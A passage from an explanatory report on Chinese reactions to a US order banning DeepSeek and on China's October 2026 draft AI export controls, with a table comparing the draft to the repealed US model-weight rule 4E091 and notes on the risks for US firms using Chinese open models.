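China's Commerce Ministry criticized the DeepSeek order on October 20, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the order discriminatory and said it disrupted normal cooperation. The ministry also objected to the sanctions over Ding's theft and asked Washington to use the two governments' existing dialogue on AI. It promised to "take all necessary measures" but did not announce any.

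The statement attributes the progress of Chinese AI companies to basic research and sustained investment. It does not mention distillation, though US agencies had published their accusations against six Chinese companies six weeks earlier.

Chinese commentators focused on the cost to Americans. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua predicted that the order would substantially raise costs for federal agencies and contractors. There is little evidence of this for the agencies, since none had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek in their operations. Ma argued more convincingly that Washington can keep the models out of its own offices but cannot stop their wider spread.

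### China's draft export controls

Four days before that statement, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October 16 draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

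The draft resembles 4E091, the American control on model weights that BIS repealed a month later. Both apply when a company puts a copy of a restricted model in another country, but neither applies when foreigners use the model over the internet. They differ most on open-source releases.

| | 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | 23 AI technologies |
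| Running a restricted model abroad | License or license exception | Covered |
| API access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Technology that is already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| New open-source releases | No license needed | Simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Status | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime |

Like 4E091, the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, but it also provides for licensing open-source exports. If those exports include the first release of a new model's weights, Moonshot might need a license to publish its next Kimi model. A simplified licensing procedure could be a formality, or it could let Beijing block the release of China's best models.

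According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies already have to register exports of the technologies listed in the draft in advance, until a final list takes effect.

For American companies that rely on Chinese open models, this creates a risk separate from theft or hidden flaws. The Ohio insurer could keep its copy of Kimi K3 whatever Beijing decides, but it could not count on getting the next version. The insurer therefore has good reason to make sure it can switch to another model, which it can do without a ban.
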